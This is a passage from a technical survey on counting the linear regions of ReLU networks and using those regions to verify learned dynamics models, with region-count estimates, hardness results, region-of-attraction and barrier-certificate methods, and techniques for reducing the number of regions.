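where N is the total number of neurons and is at least n. Depth does not appear in the formula, but it can affect the constant. For a standard random initialisation with layers of equal width, C depends on the ratio of depth to width. The bound is therefore most informative for wide networks, and a deep stack of very narrow layers could have a large T.

In a network with one input x, a region ends where the input to some neuron crosses zero, so the number of regions in an interval is at most one plus the total number of crossings. A neuron in a deep layer receives a zigzag function of x, which could cross zero many times. But to do so at a randomly chosen bias, the function would have to swing up and down over a wide range, which requires steep slopes. If the slopes are moderate, each neuron in any layer crosses zero a limited number of times on average.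 The number of regions along a line is then proportional to the number of neurons N, which suggests a count proportional to N^n for n input dimensions.

The theorem gives an upper limit per unit of volume and leaves T unspecified, so Hanin and Rolnick use a heuristic to estimate the number of regions. With the usual scaling of the initial weights, the gradients of the neurons' inputs have the same average size and spread of directions in every layer. A neuron in a later layer should therefore split regions about as often as a first-layer neuron would. This suggests that a deep network has, on average, about as many regions over the whole space as a single layer with the same number of neurons, or roughly N^n/n!. For 40 neurons in the plane, the estimate is 800 for all three arrangements in the table above, including the four layers of 10, whose maximum is at least 875,000.

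The theorem assumes one output and a dynamics model has n, but this doesn't matter because the output layer has no ReLUs and so adds no region boundaries. The assumption that weights are not reused does matter, because it excludes a network that chains copies of one model to predict several steps. Vincent and Schwager's ten-step van der Pol network is of this kind, yet the estimate is still within a factor of three. The estimate for its 400 neurons is 80,000 regions, and the network has 33,946.

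Hanin and Rolnick prove that multiplying all the biases by a constant c scales the whole pattern of regions by c without changing the total number. But the verifier's domain stays the same size, so the number of regions inside it can change a great deal. In Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, the initial biases have a standard deviation of 0.001, which puts many of the boundaries close to the origin. If all the biases are exactly zero, the theorem does not apply and the count is lower. For example, a single layer of 40 neurons without biases makes only 80 regions in the plane, because all 40 lines pass through the origin.

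### What training does to the count

The theorem does not guarantee that the constants C and B stay small during training, as Hanin and Rolnick acknowledge, so they counted regions while networks trained. In one experiment, they trained networks of various shapes to classify MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Counting all the regions in 784 dimensions is infeasible, so they counted those on planes through the origin and two training images. The counts began near N²/2, dipped slightly early in training, and then recovered. After 20 passes through the data, the counts had changed little.

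A simple task might not need many regions, so Hanin and Rolnick also trained networks to memorise random labels of points in the plane, a task for which more regions should help. The networks had three layers of 32 neurons and started with about as many regions as the estimate for 96 neurons, 96²/2 = 4,608. The count rose during training, and rose further when the network had more to memorise, but it stayed within a small constant factor of its starting value. With the largest amount to memorise, training failed and the count did not rise in the same way. Changing the learning rate or the scale of the initial weights made no large difference to the count.

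In their paper on the complexity of linear regions, Hanin and Rolnick also measured the distance from a typical input to the nearest region boundary. For networks with N neurons trained on MNIST, the average distance stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, so doubling the number of neurons roughly halves the distance.

Complete lists of regions offer a more direct test, because they count regions in the full input space and not just on a plane or line. The table below compares four such counts with the estimate and the product bound. The first two come from Vincent and Schwager, and the other two are averages that Gaines and Bi found for networks trained on synthetic data:

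| Network | Inputs | N^n/n! | Product bound | Regions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 10, random weights | 2 | 200 | 3,136 | 166 |
| Two layers of 20, van der Pol model | 2 | 800 | 44,521 | 248 |
| Four layers of 16, trained | 4 | 699,051 | 40 trillion | about 620,000 |
| Four layers of 16, trained | 5 | 8.9 million | 2.2 quadrillion | about 5 million |

The estimate is too high in all four cases, by at most a factor of about three. The product bound is 19 times the count for the smallest network and hundreds of millions of times for the largest. García Soto and Prabhakar's bounds for random networks were similarly loose.

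The van der Pol model is furthest below the estimate, probably in part because an enumeration for a dynamics model normally covers a bounded domain, while N^n/n! applies to the whole space. Vincent and Schwager do not state the domain for either of their two networks in the table. The model has 40 neurons but only 248 regions, about as many as 22 lines would make if every pair crossed inside the domain (254). Training may also have reduced the count, since the oscillator's equations are smooth and nearly linear close to the origin.

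A bounded domain is unlikely to explain the gap for Gaines and Bi's networks. Their searches of single-layer networks found almost exactly the full R(16, 5) = 6,885 regions, which suggests the searches covered the whole space. The layers of 16 neurons are fairly narrow for five inputs, so the bottleneck effect may explain part of the gap.

The number of inputs matters more than the number of neurons in these comparisons. Adding a fifth input to the 64-neuron networks multiplied the number of regions by about eight. Robinson and colleagues make the same point with two small networks. One has two inputs and three layers of ten neurons, and the other has four inputs and two layers of five. Their estimated region counts are similar, at 450 and 417, although the first network has three times as many neurons.

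### Controllers and other recent measurements

If the verifier composes the model with a control network, the controller's neurons add regions too. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) trained control networks of 18 different shapes, with 32 to 192 neurons in one to four layers, to move simulated bodies such as HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. They counted the region boundaries that a trajectory crosses, joining successive states with straight lines to include the regions in between.

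Training only moderately concentrated small regions where the controller spends its time. They had expected a stronger effect, because small regions allow finer control. Along the finished controller's trajectories, the number of crossings rose by about 50% during training. Divided by the number of neurons and the trajectory length, the counts for all network shapes agreed to within about 30%, with slightly more crossings in deeper networks. Along random lines through the origin, the number of crossings was roughly proportional to the number of neurons and hardly changed during training, as Hanin and Rolnick had found for image classifiers.

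Cohan and colleagues also trained controllers to imitate an expert controller's recorded decisions. These networks had far fewer crossings along their trajectories, and the number did not generally increase during training. This case is closer to a dynamics model, which also learns from a fixed set of recorded examples. It suggests that training a dynamics model need not raise the number of crossings much. The comparison is indirect, because a controller outputs actions and a dynamics model outputs states.

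HalfCheetah's state has n = 17 dimensions, so for a controller with N = 192 neurons, the estimate N^n/n! gives about 10^24 regions. A trajectory may cross only a few hundred regions, but an abstraction of the whole domain would need a cell for every region in it.

Counts from sampled states can also mislead. *Discrete Functional Geometry of ReLU Networks via ReLU Transition Graphs* (2025) reports that the number of regions found on a dense grid of points in the plane rose from 8 for the narrowest network to 9,998 for a width of 1,024. The entropy of the regions, which is largest when every region contains the same number of points, levelled off beyond a width of 512. The paper takes this to mean that the additional regions lie away from the data and contribute little.

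A simpler explanation is that the grid had too few points to detect all the regions. The entropy at the largest width is 9.210, the natural logarithm of 9,998, so the points were spread almost evenly over the regions, as they would be if the grid had about 10,000 points and nearly every one lay in its own region. A single layer of 1,024 neurons would have 524,801 regions in the plane if its lines were in general position, far more than such a grid could detect. The number of different patterns among sampled states is a valid lower bound on the region count, but it is a poor estimate of the total once most samples have their own pattern.

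### Why the exact count is hard to compute

Counting a given network's regions exactly is intractable in general, so there is unlikely to be a fast formula that a verifier could use instead of listing them. Stargalla and colleagues prove that the problem is #P-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, under all six definitions of a region. The class #P consists of problems of counting solutions that are each easy to check, such as the assignments of true and false that satisfy a logical formula. A polynomial-time algorithm for any #P-hard problem would make every problem in #P solvable in polynomial time, which few computer scientists think possible.

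The formula R(N, n) applies to hyperplanes in general position, so it does not contradict the result that counting regions is #P-hard. The hard cases have special weights built from a graph, with one input per node and one neuron per edge. Each neuron computes the difference between the inputs at the two ends of its edge. Each region then corresponds to one way of directing the edges without creating a cycle, and counting these ways is #P-hard. A trained network is unlikely to have such weights, but even with hyperplanes in general position, the formula does not give the number of regions inside a bounded domain.

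Stargalla and colleagues' hardness results for approximate counting cover only the four definitions of a region that depend on the function alone: convex, open connected, closed connected and affine regions. For networks with n inputs and three or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard to estimate the number of regions within a factor smaller than 2^n + 1. They prove this by converting a logical formula with n variables into a network. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the network outputs zero everywhere and has one region. Otherwise, each satisfying assignment adds 2^n small regions around one corner of a cube, so the network has at least 2^n + 1 regions. An algorithm that guaranteed a more accurate estimate could distinguish these cases and so decide whether the formula can be satisfied, which is NP-hard.

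With two hidden layers, the approximation factor ruled out is smaller but still nearly exponential in n. Even deciding whether such a network has more than one region is NP-complete, but with one hidden layer this takes polynomial time. With three or more hidden layers, no randomised polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee, with high probability, an estimate of the number of regions to whatever accuracy is chosen, unless NP-hard problems have efficient randomised algorithms.

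These proofs do not carry over to activation regions, which abstractions usually use as cells. A network that outputs zero everywhere can still have many neurons that switch, and therefore many activation regions. It remains open whether an efficient algorithm can approximate the number of activation regions. For one hidden layer, this problem is the same as approximating the number of pieces into which a set of hyperplanes cuts a space, and Stargalla and colleagues know of no good algorithm for that.

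The hardness results also concern networks whose number of inputs can grow without limit. If the state dimension and the number of layers are fixed, the product bound and the running time of an algorithm that splits regions layer by layer are both polynomial in the width, but the degree rises with the dimension. Stargalla and colleagues note that, for the four function-based definitions and two or more hidden layers, any counting algorithm is unlikely to avoid this rise, because recent work shows that the problem is W[1]-hard with respect to the number of inputs.

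Time limits the counting of activation regions more than memory does. A program that tests all 2^N patterns one by one only has to store a running total, and Stargalla and colleagues use this to prove that polynomial memory is enough. At a millisecond per pattern, however, testing every pattern for a 40-neuron network would take about 35 years.

### Estimating the count before enumerating

No method has a useful guarantee, but a rough estimate is often enough to decide whether to start an enumeration. The first step is to compute bounds on every neuron's input over the domain and discard the stable neurons, which never switch within it. Stable neurons add no boundaries, so the product bound remains valid when only the remaining neurons are counted. Using the number of remaining neurons as N in N^n/n! also adapts that estimate to the domain, but this is only a heuristic.

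Counting the region boundaries along lines through the domain provides a further check. A program can find every boundary on a line exactly by going through the layers in order, as Cohan and colleagues did, and this takes little time even when the state has many dimensions. If a typical line crosses far fewer boundaries than there are neurons, the number of regions in the domain is probably well below N^n/n!.

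The estimate is off by a factor of three for the van der Pol model, but an error of that size rarely changes the decision. Gaines and Bi stopped listing the regions of their house-price network after 8 million, and the estimate for that network is about 1.8 trillion.

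## Safety and stability results computed region by region

A verifier that has listed a model's regions can prove statements about its trajectories without building the graph of cells. Vincent and Schwager do this for three learned dynamics models by representing sets of states exactly, as unions of polytopes, and computing one preimage after another. This method keeps each state's position within its cell, so it has no aggregation error, but the sets can require thousands of polytopes.

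Other researchers reduce computation by examining only the regions relevant to a property, such as those on the boundary of a set that trajectories must not leave. In most of these studies, the dynamics have a known formula, and the network is a controller or a safety certificate.

### Growing a region of attraction

A region of attraction is a set of states whose trajectories all converge to the same stable fixed point. Vincent and Schwager begin by looking for fixed points. In a region with the map x → Ax + b, a fixed point has to satisfy

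(I − A)x = b,

where I is the identity matrix. If this linear equation has exactly one solution and the solution lies in the interior of the region, it is a fixed point of the model. A solution outside the region does not count, because a different map applies there.

The fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue of A has a magnitude below 1. Only this one map applies close to the fixed point, so a small deviation y from the fixed point changes as y → Ay and shrinks to zero. Existing algorithms can then find a polytope around the fixed point that the map sends into itself. Because y → Ay is linear, any scaled copy of this polytope has the same property, so the verifier can shrink the polytope until it fits inside the region. The shrunken polytope is the seed, a first small region of attraction.

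The verifier enlarges the seed by adding its preimage, then the preimage of the larger set, and so on. Every state in the set after t rounds reaches the seed within t steps and converges from there. The user can therefore stop after any round and still have a valid region of attraction. With enough rounds, the set includes any given state that converges to the fixed point, because that state's trajectory must eventually enter the seed.

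A model with one neuron shows the procedure. On the interval [−1, 2], let

f(x) = x/2 + 1.5·ReLU(x − 1).

The map is x/2 for x ≤ 1, and its fixed point at 0 is stable because the slope is 0.5. For x > 1 the map is 2x − 1.5, and its fixed point at 1.5 is unstable because the slope is 2. The interval [−1, 1] can serve as the seed. States above 1 enter it in one step if 2x − 1.5 ≤ 1, so the upper end moves to 1.25. The next two rounds move the upper end to 1.375 and 1.4375, and further rounds bring it closer to 1.5 without reaching it. States above 1.5 move away from it.

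The usual alternative to the preimage method is to search for a Lyapunov function, which decreases along every trajectory. Vincent and Schwager point to very small piecewise-affine systems that are known to be stable but for which several such searches fail. The preimage method does not require a Lyapunov function, but each round can produce more polytopes than the last.

### When preimages stay in one piece

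In the tent map with slopes 1.5 and −1.5, the states that enter [0, 0.3] in one step are those in [0, 0.2] and [0.8, 1]. This preimage has two pieces because the map folds the interval at 0.5. A search that moved only between neighbouring regions of the preimage would find only one piece, so the verifier has to visit every region in the domain.

If the model is a homeomorphism, meaning it is continuous and has a continuous inverse, the preimage of a connected set is also connected. The verifier can then trace the preimage from each region to its neighbours, just as it traces an image.

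Vincent and Schwager test for this with a known condition on PWA functions. For each r from 1 to n, they compute the determinant of the top-left r × r block of every region's matrix A. If, for each r, these determinants are nonzero and have the same sign in all regions, the model is a homeomorphism. In one dimension, this means all the slopes have the same sign. In two dimensions, the top-left entry of A must have the same sign in all regions, and so must the determinant of A.

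The sign of the full determinant shows whether a map preserves or reverses orientation. If the sign changes between two neighbouring regions, the model folds the space along their shared face. The smaller blocks also matter because a map of the plane can preserve orientation everywhere and still wrap around a point twice, which would give most states two predecessors.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A rotation by 90 degrees is invertible but fails the test because the top-left entry of its matrix is zero. A failed test only adds time, since the verifier can search the whole domain instead.

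Vincent and Schwager were surprised that many of their networks passed, because they had not trained them to be invertible. One likely reason is that the networks imitate differential equations over short time steps. Such equations can be run backwards. A state also changes little over a short step, so an accurate model has matrices close to the identity, for which all the determinants in the test are 1.

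The test needs only the regions of the one-step model, because a composition of homeomorphisms is also a homeomorphism. If the domain is bounded, however, the part of a connected preimage inside it can still be in separate pieces. If the computation misses a piece, the computed region of attraction is smaller than it could be, but every state in it still converges.

### Three learned dynamics models

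Vincent and Schwager's first model is a van der Pol oscillator running backwards in time. Reversing time makes the origin stable, and a closed curve bounds its nonconvex region of attraction. The network has 248 regions, predicts the state a tenth of a second ahead, and passes the invertibility test.

The states that reach the seed in T steps were computed as a single preimage through T chained copies of the network, for T = 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. Because the preimage is connected, the search had to explore only 2,735 of the ten-step network's 33,946 regions. This took 1 minute on a 2013 laptop, compared with 16 minutes for the full search. As T increases, the computed set approaches the true oscillator's region of attraction.

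The second model is a pendulum with a motor at its pivot. Its state is an angle θ, measured from the upright position, and an angular speed. The motor can apply a torque of up to 5 newton metres in either direction. The domain covers angles up to 180 degrees either way and speeds up to 180 degrees per second. The hanging position lies at the edge of the domain, so the pendulum may not pass through it. The goal is to find the states from which the motor can keep the pendulum within the domain forever, which form a control invariant set.

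For this problem, Vincent and Schwager gave the model's 217 regions to MPT3, a Matlab toolbox for PWA systems. MPT3 starts with the whole domain and keeps only the states from which some allowed torque leads back into the domain. It then repeats this with the smaller set until a round removes nothing. The remaining set is control invariant, and it is the largest such set in the domain because no round removes a state that the motor could keep in the domain indefinitely. The calculation converged after 61 rounds and 10 hours, and the resulting set consists of 958 polytopes.

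The set has three separate parts. In the middle part, the motor can keep the pendulum from swinging all the way down. In the other two, it can only keep the pendulum from passing through the hanging position, on one side or the other. This agrees with the physics, since the motor can hold the pendulum still only within about 31 degrees of upright or of hanging. Gravity exerts a torque of 9.81·sin θ newton metres on the pendulum, which has a mass of 1 kilogram and a length of 1 metre. A method that looks for a single convex set or ellipsoid could not have found all three parts.

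Working inwards guarantees nothing until the sets converge. If the user had stopped after nine hours, the remaining set might still have contained states that the motor can't keep inside it. The number of regions is also a poor guide to how much computation follows the enumeration. The pendulum has fewer regions than the oscillator, but each round has to project polytopes from the three-dimensional space of states and torques onto the plane, and the sets break into more and more pieces.

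The third model describes the aeroplane that taxis using a camera. Its state is the distance from the centreline, up to 5 metres, and the heading error, up to 15 degrees. The aeroplane moves at 5 metres per second, and the combined network predicts the state 0.2 seconds ahead. Listing the network's 93,298 regions took 44 hours. Vincent and Schwager found that the network passes the invertibility test and has three fixed points, two of them stable.

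At most one of the two fixed points can be the intended state, on the centreline with no heading error, so the modelled aeroplane settles into a state its designers did not intend from some starting states. A handful of simulations could easily miss this, but solving one linear equation in each region finds every isolated fixed point that does not lie exactly on a boundary.

Chaining copies of such a large network was impractical, so Vincent and Schwager used the one-step model repeatedly. They explored only connected preimages and merged polytopes after each step to describe the set with as few as possible. After 51 steps, or about ten seconds of taxiing, the regions of attraction of the two fixed points together consisted of 13,805 polytopes. Earlier methods for computing regions of attraction of piecewise-affine systems had handled about 1,000 regions. They write that an established method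 that finds a Lyapunov function by linear programming would have needed about 400,000 variables for this model.

### Certificates defined on the model's own regions

A verifier can avoid computing preimages repeatedly if it finds a single function that proves the property. The simplest candidate is the distance from the origin. García Soto and Prabhakar use it to prove the stability of a known linear system with two state variables, controlled by a small ReLU network with two hidden neurons and a ReLU on each of its two outputs. The closed loop has eight regions, and the matrix in each has a norm below 1, meaning that it shortens every vector. Every step therefore brings the state closer to the origin. The largest norm, computed from the matrices they give, is about 0.82 and occurs where the controller outputs zero.

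Testing the eigenvalues of the eight matrices would not have been enough to establish stability. Trajectories can alternate between regions, and two matrices whose eigenvalues are all below 1 in magnitude can still lengthen a vector when applied in turn. But many stable systems fail the stricter requirement that every matrix have a norm below 1.

A more flexible function can have a different slope in each region. Samanipour and Poonawala (2025), in *Replacing K-infinity Function with Leaky ReLU in Barrier Function Design*, construct such functions for dynamics that a ReLU network has learned. Their models are in continuous time, so the network outputs the velocity of the state instead of the next state. In cell i the velocity is Aᵢx + aᵢ, and they look for a continuous function h that equals sᵢ·x + tᵢ in that cell. Along every trajectory, h must satisfy

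dh/dt ≥ −αh

for a fixed positive number α. Where h is zero, this prevents it from falling, so a trajectory that starts in the set h ≥ 0 can never leave it. Such a function is called a barrier function.

Inside a cell, dh/dt is sᵢ·(Aᵢx + aᵢ), so both sides of the condition are affine in x. If the condition holds at a cell's corners, it holds throughout the cell. The unknowns sᵢ and tᵢ also enter the condition linearly, so one linear program over the corners of all the cells can find h. The program makes h negative at the edge of the domain and positive at as many interior corners as possible.

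The linear program always has a solution, but the solution may not certify anything. If h cannot be made negative at some corner on the edge of the domain, Samanipour and Poonawala split the cells there and solve the program again. They do the same with interior cells where h is not positive. These cells need refining even though the dynamics in them are exact, because a function with one slope per cell can be too inflexible to fit the shape of an invariant set.

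Different values of α give different invariant sets. Their union is also invariant, because a trajectory that starts in one of the sets stays in it. The pointwise maximum of the separate barrier functions describes this union, and Samanipour and Poonawala prove that it is also a valid barrier function. Keeping the union takes no further optimisation, because earlier work already computed all the sets but kept only the largest. *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control* (2026) applies the same union to nonlinear systems with limits on the control input.

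Proving that a set is a region of attraction takes more than proving it is invariant, because a trajectory could stay in an invariant set without converging. In *SEROAISE*, Samanipour and Poonawala (2025) first compute an invariant set and then look for a Lyapunov-like function on that set alone. A search over the whole domain would require the function to decrease even at states that do not converge, which can shrink the region it finds. They also prove that if the velocity at some boundary point of an invariant set points strictly into the set, they can attach a small simplex (a triangle, in the plane) to the outside at that point and the larger set will still be invariant.

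The linear program covers the whole domain and has at least n + 1 unknowns for every cell. For a model with as many regions as the taxiing aeroplane's, that would be about 280,000 unknowns before any refinement.

### Checking invariance on the boundary

If the user already has a candidate invariant set, the verifier can ignore most of the domain, because in continuous time a trajectory can leave a set only by crossing its boundary. Nagumo's theorem states that a closed set is invariant exactly when the velocity at every boundary point leads into the set or along the boundary.

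Jouret, Saoud and Olaru (2023), in *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers*, apply this theorem to known linear systems with a ReLU-type controller. The candidate set is a polytope, possibly with polytope-shaped obstacles cut out. The controller's regions divide each face of the candidate into pieces. On a piece of the face c·x = d, the closed loop has a velocity of the form Ax + b, so the outward part of the velocity, c·(Ax + b), is an affine function of x and is therefore largest at a corner of the piece. The candidate is invariant if and only if the outward part is at most zero at every corner of every piece, with the opposite sign for the faces of obstacles. A failed test therefore proves that some trajectory leaves the set.

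To find the pieces, the method splits the state space layer by layer and drops any region that does not touch the boundary. Dropping a region also removes all the smaller regions that later layers would have split it into.

For a robot moving in a plane with two obstacles, checking a controller with two hidden layers of 16 neurons each involved 125 regions and took 28 seconds. With 256 neurons per layer, there were 1,835 regions and the check took 76 minutes. The number of regions rose about 15-fold for 16 times as many neurons. Roughly linear growth is expected along a one-dimensional boundary in the plane, whereas the number of regions in the whole plane would normally grow with the square of the number of neurons.

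A second experiment varied the number of state variables. The system is a row of wagons joined by springs and dampers, and each wagon adds a position and a velocity. The controller always has two hidden layers of eight neurons:

| State variables | Regions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 6 s |
| 4 | 253 | 62 s |
| 6 | 1,937 | 384 s |
| 8 | 8,120 | 1,629 s |

Each additional wagon multiplied the number of regions by four to eight, even with only 16 neurons. The runs used an ordinary 2016 laptop, so they could be much faster now, but the growth would be the same.

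The boundary test does not directly apply to a neural dynamics model that predicts the next state, because a state inside the set can leave it in one step without landing on the boundary. For example, the tent map on [0, 1] with slopes 2.4 and −2.4 sends both endpoints to 0 but sends 0.5 to 1.2, outside the interval. A verifier that checked only the endpoints would wrongly report that the interval is invariant.

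An invertible model cannot behave like this, at least if the candidate is bounded and has no holes. Such a model maps the candidate's boundary onto the boundary of the candidate's image. If the image's boundary lies in the candidate, so does everything it encloses. A discrete-time model that passes Vincent and Schwager's test could therefore be checked on boundary regions alone, although the test itself requires a full list of regions.

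### Barrier certificates along their zero level set

The set of states that the user considers safe is often not invariant. A car driving at high speed towards a wall one metre away has not hit anything, but no controller can stop it in time. A safety proof therefore requires a smaller set that excludes such states. One approach is to train a ReLU network h to describe this set. The network is a valid barrier certificate if h is at least zero on all the initial states and negative on all the unsafe ones, and if no trajectory leaves the set h ≥ 0. Training on samples does not guarantee these conditions, so the network needs checking afterwards.

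In this work the dynamics are known and the cells are the certificate's activation regions. For the last condition, only the regions that contain states with h = 0 matter. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) finds them by a neighbour search. It draws a line from an initial state, where h is positive, to an unsafe state, where h is negative, so h is zero somewhere on the line. From a region that contains such a state, the search moves to neighbouring regions and keeps those in which a linear program finds a state with h = 0.

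Their systems have a control input, so each check determines whether some allowed input keeps the state in the set. The dynamics can be nonlinear, and an exact check then takes a lot of computation, so they first try simpler conditions that are sufficient but not necessary for safety, and call an exact solver only where these fail. They also have to check the places where several regions meet, because h has no single slope there.

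*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) shows that the points where regions meet need no separate check in systems without a free control input. Let w be the slope of h in a region and v(x) the velocity of the state. The set h ≥ 0 is invariant exactly when, in every region containing a full-dimensional piece of the boundary h = 0, w·v(x) ≥ 0 at every state on that piece. Where several pieces meet at a corner, each piece's inequality also holds at the corner because v is continuous. If k regions meet there, an earlier method might need to examine up to 2^k − 1 combinations of them, while the new condition needs at most k checks.

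The condition is also necessary, so a violation proves that the certificate is wrong. Ren and colleagues tested 24 trained certificates, verifying 17 and refuting seven. A system whose certificate is refuted may still be safe, but the share of failures shows that trained certificates need checking.

The largest runs of the two groups were:

| Work | State variables | Certificate's hidden layers | Boundary regions | Time |
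|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, obstacle avoidance | 3 | One of 128 | 5,778 | 20.6 s |
| Zhang and colleagues, spacecraft rendezvous | 6 | Four of 8 | 4,918 | 60.1 s |
| Zhang and colleagues, test system | 8 | Four of 16 | 3,984 | 22.4 s |
| Ren and colleagues, nonlinear system | 3 | Two of 96 | 15,558 | 5.5 h |
| Ren and colleagues, linear system | 4 | Two of 24 | 11,522 | 6.3 h |
| Ren and colleagues, nonlinear system | 6 | Two of 12 | 7,728 | 8.6 h |

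The times differ far more than the region counts. Listing the regions took almost all of the 8.6 hours in the last row, and checking them took only 13 seconds. Ren and colleagues solve two linear programs for each of a region's inequalities to decide whether the region contains a full-sized piece of the boundary, which probably explains part of the difference. They compared their software with a 2023 method, not SEEV, and the two groups used different systems and computers, so we can't tell from the table which approach is faster on the same problem.

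Restricting the search to the boundary should lower the exponent of the region count by one, because the boundary has one dimension fewer than the state space. The two-dimensional certificates of Ren and colleagues fit this well. With a single layer of 32, 64, 96 and 128 neurons, the boundary passes through 48, 98, 146 and 188 regions respectively, which is nearly proportional to the number of neurons. By comparison, 128 lines in general position would divide the whole plane into 8,257 regions. In six dimensions the reduction matters less, since the exponent only falls from six to five.

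Zhang and colleagues also reduce the number of boundary regions during training by adding a penalty when nearby states on the boundary have different activation patterns. For a spacecraft certificate with four layers of eight neurons, the strongest penalty cut the number from 6,371 to 627, and the certified set still covered the same share of the safe states. With two layers of 16 neurons, the number fell from 204,175 under a weak penalty to 13,930 under the strongest. Without any penalty, verification ran out of time. In one obstacle-avoidance case, however, the penalty reduced the regions from 40 to 13, but the certified set covered about 6% less of the safe states.

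### Learned dynamics and the number of state variables

Vincent and Schwager learned the dynamics of three systems, each with only two state variables. The results with six or eight state variables come from systems with known dynamics, in which the network is a controller or a certificate.

Part of the reason is that an engineer can choose the certificate. It only has to separate the initial states from the unsafe ones, so a network with 16 neurons may be enough, and training can keep its boundary simple. A dynamics model has to predict well wherever the system can go, which usually takes more neurons. The model's activation regions also matter throughout the domain when the verifier computes regions of attraction or control invariant sets.

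A verifier can combine a certificate with a learned model that outputs velocities by cutting each boundary piece of the certificate along the model's regions. The velocity is then affine on every smaller piece, so in a system without a free control input, each check needs only a linear program instead of a nonlinear solver. The verifier would still need only the model's regions near the boundary. Jouret and colleagues plan a related step for their method, approximating a nonlinear system with a ReLU-type network so that the closed loop becomes piecewise affine. To apply the result to the original system, they would also have to bound the approximation error along the boundary.

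## Dynamics models built or reduced to have few regions

A verifier given a finished network has to work with the regions training produced, but an engineer can reduce their number before verification by training with only a few ReLUs, shrinking a large model after training, or proving that a small network stays close to the original model. All three methods lose some accuracy. They also differ in whether the small model replaces the original. If it doesn't, a proof about the small model covers the original only if a proved error bound links the two.

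### Recurrent networks with a few ReLUs

Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, limit the number of ReLUs directly. Their model is a recurrent network, which feeds its output back in as its next input. Its state z has M coordinates. The first few are the observed variables, and the rest are hidden coordinates that carry extra information from one step to the next. The next state is

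z(t+1) = Az(t) + Wφ(z(t)) + h,

where A is a diagonal matrix, W is a full matrix and h is a vector. The function φ leaves the first M − P coordinates unchanged and applies the ReLU to the last P.

Each ReLU acts on a single coordinate, so it switches between off and on at the hyperplane where that coordinate is zero. The signs of the last P coordinates therefore determine the region, and there are 2^P regions, each defined by P inequalities. A verifier can list them all without a search. On each region the model is the affine map z → (A + WD)z + h, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 0 for every ReLU that is off and 1s on the rest of the diagonal. With M = 20, a ReLU on every coordinate would give about a million regions, while P = 2 gives four.

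Four regions are enough for the Lorenz system, a model of atmospheric convection with three variables. Its trajectories circle in one of two lobes and switch between them irregularly. With M = 20 and P = 2, the trained network uses only three of the four regions. Two contain unstable fixed points, and trajectories spiral outwards around these points in the lobes. The third contains a saddle point between them. For the Rössler system, another chaotic system with three variables, one ReLU and two regions are enough. Trajectories spiral outwards in one region, cross into the other, and return after about half a cycle. Both results closely match the smallest piecewise affine versions that earlier researchers built by hand. The regions and the transitions between them were the same across 20 training runs.

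These minimal models get the overall structure right but miss some of the geometry and timing. A Rössler network with ten ReLUs reproduces the shape of the trajectories almost perfectly. It has 1,024 regions, but in one such network the trajectories visited only 45 and spent 80% of their time in four. A network with 100 coordinates and two ReLUs reproduced a human electrocardiogram using three regions. Nearby trajectories of this network separate at a rate of 1.96 per second, compared with 2.19 for the recording. Brenner and colleagues caution that not every system may allow so few regions.

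They measure accuracy by comparing the way long trajectories of the model spread over the state space with the way the system's do. This is sensible for chaotic systems, in which small prediction errors grow quickly, but it gives no bound on the error of a single step, and a proof about the physical system would need one.

### Training a large network and then reducing it

A network with the minimum number of ReLUs is hard to train, even if suitable weights exist. In *From Redundancy to Minimality*, Tamura and Tanaka (2026) therefore train an almost-linear network with ten ReLUs and then remove the surplus ones.

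Fixed points limit how few regions a model can have. A region contains at most one fixed point if the linear equation for its fixed points has a single solution. A model that reproduces Q fixed points, none of them on a boundary, therefore needs at least Q regions. Since P ReLUs allow at most 2^P patterns, it also needs at least log₂ Q ReLUs, rounded up. The Lorenz network meets both bounds exactly, with three fixed points, three visited regions and two ReLUs.

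The bounds do not guarantee that a model of that size can be accurate, because reproducing the trajectories may also require regions without a fixed point. Vincent and Schwager's taxiing aeroplane example has three fixed points, so the bound is three regions, but their network has 93,298.

Tamura and Tanaka's program reduces a network by replacing ReLUs with the identity function, which outputs its input unchanged. Each replacement removes one hyperplane and merges the regions on its two sides. The program searches all combinations of ReLUs to replace, but abandons a branch as soon as two regions with different fixed points would merge, because replacing more ReLUs could never separate them. The search takes about 0.2 seconds for ten ReLUs and 10 seconds for 14. In one example, the program cut the number of visited regions from 31 to five and left three ReLUs.

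Merging neighbours that share an affine map leaves a model unchanged, but this kind of merging does not. Where a ReLU was off, its coordinate contributed nothing to Wφ(z), and now it contributes a negative value. The reduced network therefore needs retraining, which starts from the large network's weights. During the first 200 epochs, each selected unit computes

(1 − a)·max(0, x) + a·x,

with a rising from 0 to 1, so the change from ReLU to identity is gradual. Additional training terms keep the reduced network's states, and the signs of its remaining ReLU coordinates, close to those of the large one.

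The table shows how often this produced a minimal model of four chaotic systems, starting from 30 large networks for each. The first three are versions of the Chua system, whose trajectories circle in several separate scrolls. A retrained network counts as a success if its trajectories visit the right number of regions and the right number of those regions contain a fixed point. The last column gives the share of true fixed points that the retrained networks place approximately correctly.

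| System | Fixed points | Regions required | Success, direct training | Success, reduction and retraining | Fixed points placed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chua, 3 scrolls | 5 | 5 | 23% | 82% | 99% |
| Chua, 4 scrolls | 7 | 7 | 3% | 49% | 96% |
| Chua, 5 scrolls | 9 | 9 | 3% | 8% | 81% |
| Dadras | 5 | 6 | 0% | 15% | 22% |

For the five-scroll system, the main obstacle was finding a reduction to retrain. Only 5 of the 30 large networks yielded a reduction with nine regions, so the procedure could have succeeded at most 17% of the time, even if retraining never failed. For the three-scroll system, 26 of the 30 yielded a suitable reduction, and retraining then nearly always worked.

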